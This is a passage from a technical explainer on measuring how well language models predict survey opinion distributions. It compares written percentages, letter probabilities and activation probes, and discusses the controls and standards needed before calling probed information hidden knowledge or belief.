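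The advantage of percentages persists in far more capable models. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared percentages with repeated single answers on a personality questionnaire and several economic games. These are not opinion polls, but the questionnaire has a similar form, with five-point agreement scales. For each single answer, the prompt described a different person by either their demographics or their answers to the other 49 questions. The percentages came from a question about the whole population. The table shows Wasserstein distances on the questionnaire.

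| Model | Single answers, from demographics | Percentages, same task | Single answers, from 49 other answers | Percentages, same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Centaur-70B | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

When the prompt gave only demographics, the three general-purpose models had about twice as much error in single answers as in percentages. With 49 other answers in the prompt, single answers had slightly less error than percentages. These models can evidently produce a varied population when the prompts supply the variety, but they do not add enough variety themselves.

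In contrast, Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, gave much better single answers than percentages. Across the tasks, its simulated answers had 93% of the human standard deviation, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose models. A model's training therefore determines whether it describes people better than it imitates them.

Asking for written reasoning before the answer does not reliably help. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models simulate 52 Koreans choosing instant noodles under 12 promotions. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real choices was 0.264 without reasoning, 0.286 with free reasoning and 0.290 with reasoning in a fixed structure. These differences are small. Moon and colleagues suggest that a written justification commits the model to one answer and so narrows the distribution, but they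 did not measure this narrowing separately.

The results on political surveys are more mixed. When Ahnert and colleagues had models reason before choosing an answer, predictions for subgroups improved slightly on three of the four surveys. Two Qwen models with a built-in reasoning mode did not predict subgroups consistently better with it switched on. If Moon and colleagues are right about the cause, reasoning should do less harm when models give percentages, because percentages can express variety even after a one-sided justification.

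### When a flat guess looks like knowledge

Liu and colleagues examined in what respects percentages score better. They asked three open models to predict how people in 66 countries and regions answered World Values Survey questions. In the table, alignment is one minus the normalized Wasserstein distance. The top-answer score compares only the model's most likely answer with the country's most common one. It is 1 if they match and falls in proportion to their distance on the answer scale.

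| Model | Alignment, letters | Alignment, percentages | Top-answer score, letters | Top-answer score, percentages | Same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.765 | 0.875 | 0.799 | 0.809 | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.804 | 0.865 | 0.813 | 0.791 | 62.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.779 | 0.843 | 0.748 | 0.765 | 60.5% |

The percentages had clearly better alignment in all three models, but they were hardly better at identifying the most common answer, and in Llama they were worse. Their advantage was in the shape of the distribution, which Liu and colleagues measured with normalized entropy. This is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly spread. Real answers averaged 0.77. When no country was named, the percentages averaged 0.83 to 0.87 and the letter probabilities averaged 0.17 to 0.51. In that condition, the two methods gave the same top answer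 on 56% to 68% of questions.

A flat prediction can even score higher than one that gets the top answer right. If a group splits 40/30/20/10 on a four-point scale, a prediction that puts everything on the first option has the right top answer and an alignment of 0.67, while an even spread has an alignment of 0.83.

When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to OLMo's percentages. They scored 0.888 against Mongolia, 0.892 against the United States and 0.767 against Myanmar. An even spread scores 0.863, 0.800 and 0.750 against the same countries, so OLMo's percentages improve on it by 0.025, 0.092 and 0.017. The raw scores for Mongolia and the United States are almost equal, but the improvement is nearly four times as large for the United States. The contrast is even larger for the other two models.

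### Mixing the two distributions

Liu and colleagues propose combining the methods. Their *balanced distribution* is a weighted average of the log-probability distribution $D_{lp}$ and the verbalized distribution $D_{vb}$:

$$D=w\,D_{lp}+(1-w)\,D_{vb},\qquad 0\le w\le 1.$$

They choose $w$ to keep $D$ close to the percentages while making its top answer match that of the letter probabilities. If $t$ is the top answer of the letter probabilities, the quantity to minimize is

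$$\mathrm{TV}(D,D_{vb})+\lambda\,\max\!\Big(0,\;\max_{k\ne t}D(k)-D(t)\Big).$$

The second term is a penalty that applies whenever some other answer has overtaken $t$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Suppose the real split on the question about God and morality is 54.8/45.2, and a model writes 60/40 while its letter probabilities are 10/90. At $w=0.25$ the mixture is 47.5/52.5, which has the same top answer as the letter probabilities. Mixing therefore raises the total variation distance from 0.052 to 0.073 and changes the top answer from right to wrong.

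The same trade-off appears in the averages across six models and three datasets. Mixing raised agreement with the letter probabilities' top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the distance from the real answers from 0.288 to 0.338. Liu and colleagues consider this a good exchange and measure it with a *net utility*, defined as agreement minus distance. Letter probabilities score 100% on agreement by definition, and weighting agreement and distance equally is a choice. For forecasting a poll, the mixture is less accurate than the percentages.

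The mixture might still correct the scores that flat guesses inflate. Under it, Mongolia drops from second to tenth place for OLMo. Liu and colleagues also compared 11 countries' alignment scores with models' results on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the mixture's scores correlated with BLEnD results better than the percentages' scores did. But Mongolia is not one of the 11 countries, and the 12 comparisons are far from independent because they all reuse the same few countries. The prompts also named no country, so the scores do not measure how well a model can predict each country's opinions.

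### Are "knowledge" and "behavior" the right names?

"Knowledge" is too strong a label for percentages that are themselves an output. "Behavior", Liu and colleagues' label for the letter probabilities, is also flawed, because those probabilities can hold knowledge too. GPT-4's letter probabilities became far more accurate after a correction that left the order of the options unchanged.

Letter probabilities describe only what a model does when it must reply with a single letter. In tests by Ahnert and colleagues, large models were much more consistent across layouts when they filled in a short template with one of the options (0.74) than when their answers were read from letter probabilities (0.27). A model's answer in one format therefore does not reliably predict its answer in another.

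The first prompt also calls for a typical respondent's answer, while the second calls for the distribution of answers. A model that knew the 54.8/45.2 split exactly could answer "A" with complete confidence to the first and "55% and 45%" to the second without contradiction, but it could not consistently favor B in one and A in the other. Disagreements over the top answer are therefore stronger evidence than differences in confidence that the outputs draw on different information, although some must be near-ties because the percentages are so flat. Since the top answers are about equally accurate, there is little reason to treat the percentages as the knowledge and the letters as a distortion of it.

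Written percentages can also be guesses. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had models write the probability that a traveler would choose each of 300 US airports. The probabilities differed more between Llama models of different sizes (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.36 to 0.50) than within one model when the traveler or season changed (0.13 to 0.33), so the models cannot all be right about travelers' preferences. Estimating probabilities for 300 airports is much harder than for four answer options, but a precise-looking percentage is not a sign of knowledge in either case.

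A model's written answers are better treated as a lower bound on the information it has. If its percentages predict a group's answers better than other groups' answers do, and better than a guess that gives every option the same percentage, the model has some information about that group. If they don't, the model may lack the information, or may have it but not use it in its reply. More prompting cannot fully separate these possibilities because every prompt tests only the model's output, whereas a probe predicts the group's answers from the model's activations.

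## How does a probe read opinions from inside a model?

A *probe* is a small statistical model that uses a language model's activations to predict something, in this case how a group answered a survey question. Researchers fit it on questions whose survey results they have and test it on other questions. Fitting changes only the probe's weights, not the language model's. When the probe predicts the answers to a new question, all the information specific to that question comes from the activations.

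Jahanparast and colleagues fitted probes for 22 demographic groups in the United States and compared them with the models' own answers. The experiment has five steps:

1. Write a prompt that names a group and asks a survey question.
2. Run the model on the prompt once. Record the residual stream at the last token after every layer, along with the probabilities of the option letters.
3. Choose a layer and fit a probe that predicts the group's real opinion distribution from the recorded vector, using only the training questions.
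4. On questions kept out of the training, measure how far the probe's predictions and the letter probabilities each lie from the real answers.
5. Repeat for every layer.

### From a prompt to a vector

The prompts use the three formats from OpinionQA, and Suh and colleagues give the wording used for people in the South. The biography format includes "I currently reside in the South." The portrayal format includes "Answer the following question as if you currently reside in the South." The question-and-answer format presents the region as the answer to an earlier question. The survey question comes next, with its options in the order the survey designers chose.

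Comparing a probe with a model's letter probabilities is fair only if both come from the same prompt, because the format alone can greatly change the model's accuracy. When Suh and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B on OpinionQA, its letter probabilities had an average Wasserstein distance from the real answers of 0.138 in the question-and-answer format and 0.209 in the portrayal format, compared with 0.178 for an even spread across the answer options. A probe that predicted equally well in both formats would therefore look much better when compared with the letter probabilities from the portrayal format.

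Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, also reads the activations at the final token of a question-and-answer prompt that ends in "Answer:". By this token, the attention heads have been able to combine information about the group, the question and the options.

The remaining settings come from a secondary summary of the paper, so anyone repeating the experiment should check them against the team's public code. The summary lists three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on an earlier Llama. The probes used 603 questions with two options and 679 with three, split 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The question counts are the least certain, because the summary also mentions a set of 321 questions.

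The data has to be split by question, with all 22 versions of a question kept in the same set. If a researcher divided the prompts at random, the test set might contain Republicans' views on marijuana while the training set contained conservatives' views on the same question. The probe could then predict roughly the answer it had learned for the other group. Holding out a fifth of the 603 questions leaves about 121 for testing. With 22 groups per question, that makes some 2,660 test cases, but they are far from independent.

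### Fitting the probe

The probe is a *softmax regression*, also called multinomial logistic regression. For group $g$ and question $q$, let $x_{gq}$ be the recorded vector at one layer. The probe has a weight vector $\theta_k$ for each of the $K$ options, and predicts that the share choosing option $k$ is

$$\hat\pi_{gq}(k)=\frac{e^{\theta_k\cdot x_{gq}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\theta_j\cdot x_{gq}}}.$$

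Each product $\theta_k\cdot x_{gq}$ is a score, and with two options the split between them depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 0.41 gives a 60/40 split, 1.39 gives 80/20 and 2.20 gives 90/10.

Training adjusts the weights until the predicted shares are close to the surveyed ones. If the training loss is the KL divergence, which Suh and colleagues use for fine-tuning, each training example changes the weights by

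$$\theta_k\leftarrow\theta_k-\eta\,\big(\hat\pi_{gq}(k)-\pi_{gq}(k)\big)\,x_{gq},$$

where $\pi_{gq}$ is the real distribution and $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose the group splits 60/40 and the probe currently predicts 90/10. The error is +0.3 for option A and −0.3 for option B, so the update lowers A's score for this vector and raises B's. The secondary summary lists a squared-error loss instead. Both losses are smallest when the prediction equals the real distribution, so the choice probably matters little.

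Each recorded vector has 4,096 numbers, so a two-option probe has 8,192 weights and a three-option probe has 12,288. Both probes are tiny compared with a model of 8 billion parameters, but the two-option probe still has far more weights than the 420 or so questions available to train it. A probe with that many weights can fit its training questions closely without learning anything that applies to other questions, so it should be judged only by its results on held-out questions.

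The probe uses the same weights for every question and never receives the text of the options, although "A" may mean "favor" in one question and "oppose" in another. It can therefore do better than a fixed guess on new questions only if the activations already express the group's likely view in terms of the option letters, or at least their order. The language model must connect "Republicans", "marijuana" and "A. Yes, legal", and the probe then converts the result into percentages.

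The model computes its own letter probabilities with the same formula, using the unembedding's rows for "A" and "B" in place of $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. Fitting a probe to the last layer therefore means replacing those rows with new ones chosen to match survey data (a later experiment retrains the unembedding itself). The new rows have an unfair advantage, since nobody fitted the original rows to survey answers.

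### How much better are the predictions?

In an abstract written before the paper's acceptance, Jahanparast and colleagues report that the probes improved alignment with the real answers by 50% to 59%. The secondary summary, which covers the accepted paper, gives improvements of 66% for two-option questions and 52% for three-option questions with Llama-3.1-8B, and 67% and 50% with Mistral-7B. Alignment is measured by KL divergence, so by the summary's figures, the probes' average divergence from the real answers was between about a third and a half of that of the letter probabilities.

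The figures for Vicuna-7B were higher, at 82% and 71%, but this does not mean that Vicuna has more information about public opinion. The percentages depend on how bad the letter probabilities were to begin with, and chat models often put nearly all their probability on one letter, which leaves more room for improvement.

A 66% cut in KL divergence is also a smaller improvement than it sounds. Take the group that splits 60/40, for which a model's letter probabilities are 90/10:

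| Prediction | KL divergence | Cut compared with 90/10 | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.311 | – | 30 |
| 83/17 | 0.148 | 53% | 23 |
| 80/20 | 0.105 | 66% | 20 |
| 50/50 | 0.020 | 94% | 10 |

Moving from 90/10 to 80/20 reduces the divergence by 66%, but the prediction is still off by 20 points, which a pollster would consider useless. KL divergence falls much faster than the error in points because it penalizes large errors disproportionately. The last row is more troubling, because an uninformed guess of 50/50 reduces the divergence by 94%. If a model's answers are too extreme, flattening them can account for a large improvement. The next section covers whether the probes do more than this.

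When averaged over many questions, KL divergence can also fall sharply while the average error in percentage points rises. Suppose two questions both have a real split of 60/40, and the model predicts 99/1 on the first and 70/30 on the second. A probe predicts 90/10 and 80/20, which is better on the first question but worse on the second. The average KL divergence falls by 65%, from 0.599 to 0.208, but the average error rises slightly, from 24.5 to 25 points. Real results are unlikely to be this extreme, but the example shows why anyone repeating the experiment should also report total variation or Wasserstein distance.

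Robbani independently found an improvement as well, using a much narrower probe that read only the 128 numbers produced by a single attention head in layer 11 of Mistral-7B. The probe's predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's answers were. Robbani tested the probe on groups defined by two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, using combinations left out of its training. This differs from leaving out questions, because other groups' answers to the same question can help the probe, so the two studies' percentages are not comparable.

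### What the saving in computation covers

Jahanparast and colleagues describe the improvement as competitive with fine-tuning, at a cost nearly 300 times lower. They compare against LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices inside its layers.

The 300-fold saving seems to refer to the number of trained weights. A three-option probe has 12,288, and 300 times that is about 3.7 million, a typical size for a small set of LoRA matrices in a model like Llama-3.1-8B. The saving in computing time must be much smaller, because both methods run the whole model on every prompt. A fine-tuning step also works backward through the layers, so it takes perhaps two or three times as long as just running the model. Fine-tuning would therefore need a hundred or more passes through the data to take 300 times as long as recording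 the activations once.

A probe still takes much less computation to work with than fine-tuning. Once the activations are on disk, a researcher can fit a new probe in moments, try another layer or change the loss without running the language model again. With fine-tuning, each such change requires another full training run. But a probe predicts only what researchers fitted it to predict. A two-option probe has no output for a third option, and many survey questions use scales of four or more points.

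### Where in the model the information appears

Researchers can fit a separate probe at each layer and plot accuracy against depth. Jahanparast and colleagues found that knowledge of opinions emerges rapidly in the middle layers. According to a secondary summary, most of the rise occurs at about layers 10 to 15 of 32. Accuracy is nearly flat after that, and a probe on the last layer does about as well as the best one.

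At the left end of such a curve, before the first layer, the vector at the last token represents only that token, the colon after "Answer". It is the same for every group and every question, so a probe there always makes the same prediction. The best such prediction is the average distribution in the training data, say 55/45. This corrects overconfidence without using any information about the question, so the rise from there to the middle layers is a better measure of what the activations contribute than the gap between the probe and the letter probabilities.

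The curve shows the layer at which information becomes readable at the last token, which may be later than the layer where the model first computes it. For example, a model could compute information about Republicans at the word "Republican" in an early layer, but attention heads might not carry it to the last token until layer 12. A probe at the last token would not detect the information before then. Finding where the model first computes it would require probing the earlier tokens too.

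The flat part of the curve shows whether later layers overwrite the information while preparing the reply. If the last-layer probe is as good as the best one, a linear probe can still read the information immediately before the model turns the vector into letter probabilities.

If a researcher tests probes at 32 layers and reports the one with the best test score, part of its lead will be luck. To prevent this, the researcher can use the validation questions to choose the layer before looking at the test results. The problem grows when there are more places to choose from. Robbani correlated the distances between groups inside the model with the real differences between their answers, at each of 1,024 attention heads. Even with the group labels randomly shuffled, the best head could reach a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 by chance, depending on the traits involved. Testing 32 probes offers far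 fewer chances for a lucky result, since neighboring layers of the residual stream have much in common, but choosing the layer in advance takes no extra effort.

### Would a more flexible probe find more?

A softmax regression can use only information that lies along fixed directions in the activations. A *nonlinear probe*, such as a small neural network with a layer between input and output, can also use combinations of directions. The secondary summary reports that nonlinear and linear probes performed almost identically, with an average difference of 0.005 in KL divergence. For a prediction near 80/20 in the example above, that difference amounts to less than half a percentage point.

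This matters because a flexible probe can do some of the thinking itself. Suppose the vector at the last token were just the sum of a part $a_g$ that identifies the group and a part $b_q$ that identifies the question. With $w=\theta_A-\theta_B$, the linear probe's score difference between the two options would be

$$w\cdot x_{gq}=w\cdot a_g+w\cdot b_q.$$

The score gap between Republicans and Democrats would then be $w\cdot(a_{\text{Rep}}-a_{\text{Dem}})$ on every question. If the probe predicted that Republicans choose "A" more often than Democrats when "A" means less gun control, it would predict the same when "A" means easier access to abortion. A linear probe can get both right only if the model has already combined the group with the question. A nonlinear probe could learn some of these combinations from the survey data, so it would be harder to credit its success to the language model.

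The two kinds of probe may be nearly tied because the model has already done the combining. But they would also be nearly tied if neither captured much of the difference between groups and both did well by predicting how Americans in general answer each question. Robbani's probe of a single attention head had this weakness, and recovered almost nothing of how the groups ranked on individual questions.

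## Does a successful probe show that the model knew?

Jahanparast and colleagues say their probes recover the models' "internal knowledge of opinions". They report in their conference abstract that it matches people's answers 52% to 66% better than the models' outputs do. But a probe draws on both the model's activations and the survey answers that researchers fit it to. Its success reflects the model's knowledge only if the information about how people answer came from the activations.

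A successful probe gives us good reason to think that the model knew. Fitting a probe leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so it can't teach the model anything. The probe never receives the text of a question and has only a few hundred questions to learn from. If it can still predict how Republicans answered a new question about farm subsidies, the connection between Republicans, farm subsidies and a particular answer probably comes from the model rather than the probe.

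According to the secondary summary of the paper by Jahanparast and colleagues, the improvement averaged about 60% and appeared in all three models and all three prompt formats. Nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones, which is limited evidence that the improvement didn't come mostly from the probes. If it had, a more powerful probe should have produced a larger improvement, but a more powerful probe also overfits more easily when it has so few questions.

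### What a probe can learn from surveys

The main objection to concluding that the model knew is that survey questions follow patterns. Suppose a majority chose the first option on most training questions of the form "How important is...?" A probe can then do well on a new question of this form even if the activations indicate only the question's form. The probe would have learned how people tend to answer such questions from its training data rather than from the model.

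Overlap in subject matter raises the same problem. A proper split keeps all 22 versions of a question in the same set, but different questions about the same subject can still end up in both the training and test sets. If the training set has five questions about gun control, a sixth in the test set has new wording but a familiar topic. A stricter test would hold out whole topics or whole surveys.

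To test what the activations contribute, a researcher could fit the same regression to vectors from a small text encoder, a network that represents what a sentence is about but has learned far less about the world than the language model. If these vectors predicted opinions equally well, the activations would have supplied little more than a description of the question. Robbani used such an encoder to check whether similarities between group names could explain a different result, but did not report using it as a baseline for the probe.

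*Masked by Consensus* (2026) shows why such comparisons matter in a related problem, predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly. The study compared classifiers trained on the model's own activations with classifiers trained on a different model's activations. On standard tests, both kinds did about equally well, so their success was no evidence that a model has private information about its own accuracy. A further comparison found an advantage for the model's own activations on factual questions, but not in mathematics.

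For public opinion, a tie between two large models would be less damaging. Both could have learned what Republicans think from much the same writing, and nobody claims that only one of them has this knowledge. A tie between a large model and a weak text encoder would be much harder to reconcile with the claim that the large model knew.

### Scrambled answers as a control

A standard check on probes is the *control task*, in which researchers keep the activations and the probe but replace the real labels with arbitrary ones. In the classic version, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them. Researchers then subtract the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task. This difference, called *selectivity*, is a better measure of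 what the model contributes than raw accuracy.

This version relies on the same words appearing in both training and testing. When the test questions are all new, no probe can predict random answers to them, so selectivity would almost certainly be high. Random labels can still be useful in two other ways.

The first is to shuffle the real opinion distributions among the training questions. A probe trained on the shuffled data can learn little except the typical split, such as 55/45. Its error on the real test answers would show how much of the reported improvement comes from replacing the model's overconfident probabilities for the answer letters with that split.

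The second is to shuffle the groups within each question, so that the Republicans' answers may be labeled as the Democrats'. This keeps the public's overall opinion on each question but removes the information about which group holds which view. If a probe fitted to the shuffled answers did as well as the original probe, the original would have learned nothing about differences between groups.

The second shuffle matters because a probe can greatly improve on the model's letter probabilities without distinguishing between groups. Suppose 70% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats favor a policy, and the model's letter probabilities are 90/10 for both. The average KL divergence is 0.593. A probe that predicts 50/50 for both groups lowers it to 0.082, an 86% reduction.

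The secondary summary of the work by Jahanparast and colleagues mentions neither kind of shuffle, though it may have left out a control. The rise in accuracy in the middle layers shows that the probes learned more than the typical split, but the improvement could come from better information about the question, the group, or both. Robbani compared the probe with a predictor that ignores the group, and shuffled group labels to test a map of how groups relate to one another, but reports no random-label control for the probe.

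### A predictor that ignores the group

Robbani tested probes in Mistral-7B on groups defined by six pairs of traits, such as age and party or education and income. For each pair, the test used 250 randomly chosen questions that at least 60% of the groups had answered. The six pairs gave 33,395 combinations of group and question in total. The probes were ridge regressions, which are linear models whose weights are kept small. Each took as input all of layer 1, all of layer 11 or one attention head in layer 11. Each prediction was for a group left out of training.

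Overall, the probes' predictions were 22% to 30% closer to the survey results than the model's letter probabilities were, and they were better on 65% to 68% of individual items. For groups defined by age and party, the average Wasserstein distances were:

| Prediction | Distance from real answers |
|---|---|
| Model's letter probabilities | 0.300 |
| Letter probabilities with a fitted temperature | 0.298 |
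| Probe | 0.211 |
| Average of the other groups' real answers | 0.133 |

The second row suggests that the probe did more than correct overconfidence. If the temperature search went high enough to produce an almost even spread, that spread would have scored no better than about 0.298, much worse than the probe. The probe may still have corrected a fixed preference for certain letters, which no temperature can remove.

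The last row is the *group-blind baseline*. To predict how Democrats aged 18 to 29 answered a question, it averages all the other groups' real answers to that question. It doesn't use the group's age or party, yet its error is 37% smaller than the probe's. For education and income, its distance was 0.135 and the probe's was 0.234.

The baseline uses real answers to the question it predicts, which a pollster with a new questionnaire would not have. But the probe was also trained on those answers, because Robbani held out groups, not questions. The probe could therefore do well by identifying the question and approximating other groups' answers to it. The baseline also relies on other groups' answers, but it uses the exact figures and no language model.

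Robbani treats the probe's advantage over the letter probabilities as a reproduction of the finding by Jahanparast and colleagues that activations are more informative than answers. Robbani's result is weaker evidence than the original, which tested the probe on questions that were new to it. The original finding also isn't refuted by the fact that the baseline outperformed the probe in Robbani's test. A fair equivalent of that baseline for new questions would be a second probe that predicts one distribution per question and uses it for all 22 groups. The ordinary probe's improvement over this second probe would measure how much information it captures about particular groups.

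### Which group agrees more?

Robbani also tested directly for knowledge of group differences. For each question, the test ranked the groups by their predicted opinions and measured how well this ranking correlated with the real one. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

This test can mislead when it leaves out one group at a time. Suppose three groups agree with a statement at rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. A predictor that estimates each group by averaging the other two gives 60%, 50% and 40%, the reverse of the real order. In the actual data, this effect gave the group-blind baseline a correlation of about −0.99. Robbani avoided it by splitting the groups into halves instead.

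The probe on the whole of layer 11 then had correlations between +0.02 and +0.07, depending on the pair of traits. The probe on the single head had correlations between −0.05 and +0.07. Sampling noise in the surveys can't explain such low values, because two simulated surveys of the same groups correlated at +0.81 to +0.86. The letter probabilities had correlations of +0.06 to +0.11, so they predicted the order of the groups at least as well as the probes did.

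However, the failure could lie with the probe. Before fitting it, Robbani compressed the activations to the 128 directions along which they vary most. The data covered 250 questions, so most of those directions probably reflect differences between questions, and the compression may have discarded finer differences between groups. Compression can't explain the result for the single head, which has only 128 numbers to begin with, but one head is a small part of the model.

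Layer 11 may also be too early. Accuracy was still rising between about layers 10 and 15 in the models Jahanparast and colleagues studied, according to the secondary summary. A probe at layer 15 or later, tested on new questions, might recover more of the order. Until someone reports such a test, the evidence that probes find unexpressed knowledge of how groups differ is much weaker than the evidence that they predict opinion distributions better than letter probabilities do.

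### Probes against written percentages

Jahanparast et al. and Robbani both measure the probe's advantage over letter probabilities, which are often the worst way to get a prediction from a model. If the same model can write accurate percentages when asked, calling that information hidden is misleading.

Robbani notes that written answers may differ from letter probabilities. Neither study shows whether a probe would be more accurate than the percentages the same model writes about the same groups and questions.

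A rough calculation suggests that the difference could be large. Converting Liu and colleagues' alignment scores into distances shows that the error was 29% lower in OLMo, 31% lower in Llama and 47% lower in Qwen when the models wrote percentages than when their letter probabilities were used. These reductions are similar to or larger than the 22% to 30% that Robbani's probes achieved. The comparison is loose, because those three models have 32 to 72 billion parameters and answered questions from a different survey. Mistral-7B might be much worse at writing percentages, especially the base version that Robbani used, which was not trained to follow instructions.

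A direct comparison would also have to correct for the probe's access to survey data. The percentages a model writes tend to be spread too evenly across the answers, while a probe learns the right spread from its training data. A researcher could make the test fair by fitting a temperature to the written percentages on the same training questions.

On two-option questions, that correction can't change how the percentages rank the groups, so the ranking would be a particularly good place to look for a difference between the probe and the percentages. If the probe ranked the groups better than the corrected percentages did, the model's activations would hold information that neither form of answer expresses. If the two ranked them equally well, the letter format would be enough to explain much of the gap.

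### What hidden knowledge would require

Research on factual knowledge offers a stricter standard. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$. Let $S$ be any method of scoring answers with information from the model. The model's knowledge according to $S$ is the share of pairs that $S$ ranks correctly:

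$$K_q(S)=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\big].$$

An *external* method uses only the probabilities of the model's outputs, while an *internal* method may use activations. The model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal method's average $K$ exceeds that of every external method by more than chance would explain.

One of their test questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that the model Gemma-2-9B would generate them put the correct answer higher in only three pairs, mainly because "Volvo Buses", a correct answer, came last. When the prompt instead asked whether each candidate was correct, ranking by the probability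 of "True" got five pairs right. A linear probe ranked all eight correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For every model and type of question, the probe beat every external method they tried, by 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

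The gap ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma, and its size also depended on how well the best external method worked. Asking the model whether an answer was true always worked better than using the probability that it would generate the answer. If the comparison had left out the question about truth, Llama's gap would have looked considerably larger. A study of opinions would make an equivalent omission if it compared probes with letter probabilities but not with written percentages.

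The definition also rules out fitting the probe to the facts it is tested on. For the same reason, Gekhman and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess, such as who is married to whom. Training a probe on a thousand marriages doesn't help it predict the next one. They even excluded cases in which a person appeared as one spouse in training and as the other in testing. Opinions are far easier to guess, because other groups' answers and the answers to similar questions both reveal a good deal. Holding out the test questions satisfies the definition, but a researcher would also have to remove close variants of them from the training data to keep the probe from using those to guess the answers.

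They fitted the probe mostly to questions that the model already answered correctly, so that the probe would learn to detect when the model recognizes a right answer instead of learning the answers themselves. They give reasons for this choice but did not test the alternatives. A similar test for public opinion could train a probe only on cases where the model's written percentages are already accurate, then try it on cases where they are wrong. If the probe succeeded, it would be harder to argue that it had learned the survey answers itself during training.

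Survey questions don't have one correct answer, but the definition can be applied to pairs of groups by asking which group agrees more. The layer 11 probe in Mistral-7B had correlations of +0.02 to +0.07, which means it ordered roughly 51% to 52% of pairs correctly. Using the letter probabilities gave roughly 52% to 54%, and guessing gives 50%. The best possible score, given the survey noise, was a little over 80%. By this adapted standard, Robbani found no hidden knowledge of group differences, because an external method did at least as well as the internal one.

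### Would it count as a belief?

A model could hold information without representing it as true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for representing something as true: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They don't consider accuracy or coherence sufficient alone. Many structures inside a model could happen to satisfy the consistency conditions that probing methods look for.

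For opinions, *accuracy* means that the represented shares match the survey results. A useful standard would require these shares to match the results better than the model's probabilities for the answer letters do. They should also beat a prediction that ignores the group, since otherwise the model might be representing only the public in general.

*Coherence* means that the estimates are consistent with each other. If the probe estimates that 60% of men and 50% of women favor a law, and there are equal numbers of each, its estimate for the whole population should be 55%. The probe's formula ensures that the shares for one group on one question add up to 100%, but it doesn't make the estimates for different groups or questions consistent.

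Rewording a question is a less exact test, because wording affects how people answer. If 70% of people say they favor a law, the share who say they oppose it when the question is reversed isn't necessarily about 30%. A model that knows survey results well should reproduce such inconsistencies. Researchers usually probe for beliefs with true and false statements, a procedure that *Still no lie detector for LLMs* describes. Opinions differ from these because majorities can agree with both a statement and its negation, even though both can't be true.

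*Uniformity* means that the model represents its estimates in the same way across different domains. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* describes uniformity as a matter of degree, and as useful because a probe fitted in one domain would also work in another. The probes of Jahanparast and colleagues partly meet this requirement. Two-option and three-option questions have separate probes, but each probe uses one set of weights for all 22 groups and every topic. A stronger test would be to fit a probe to questions about the economy and try it on questions about religion.

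*Use* means that the model relies on the representation when it answers. Ordinary probing can't test this, because a probe only reads the activations. The residual stream could contain an accurate estimate of Republicans' views that has no effect on the reply. To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

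## What keeps the knowledge out of the answers?

If a model's last residual-stream vector contains a fair estimate of a group's opinions, something must keep that estimate out of the answer. Jahanparast and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the unembedding, the matrix that turns this vector into token scores. Post-training is another possible cause, because it rewards definite replies. The task itself may also be a cause, since predicting how a text continues is different from estimating how opinions are distributed in a population.

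### Retraining the unembedding

The case against the unembedding starts from the layer curve. A probe on the last layer does about as well as the best one, so the information is still present one step before the output, and almost nothing but the unembedding lies in between. To test this, the team froze every other weight in Llama-3.1-8B and trained only the unembedding on survey answers. The secondary summary of the paper by Jahanparast and colleagues gives the resulting cuts in KL divergence, compared with the original letter probabilities:

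| Trained part | Two-option questions | Three-option questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding only | 61.8% | 46.4% |
| Separate probe | 66% | 52% |

Retraining the unembedding achieved 94% and 89% of the probe's improvement, and 75% to 78% of the improvement from LoRA fine-tuning, which also changes what the layers compute.

The close match between the first two rows follows almost directly from the mathematics. Let $x$ be the last vector and $u_k$ the unembedding's row for option letter $k$. Every letter's probability has the same denominator $Z$, a sum over the whole vocabulary, and this cancels when one rescales the probabilities over the $K$ options:

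$$q(k)=\frac{e^{u_k\cdot x}/Z}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{u_j\cdot x}/Z}=\frac{e^{u_k\cdot x}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{u_j\cdot x}},\qquad Z=\sum_{w}e^{u_w\cdot x}.$$

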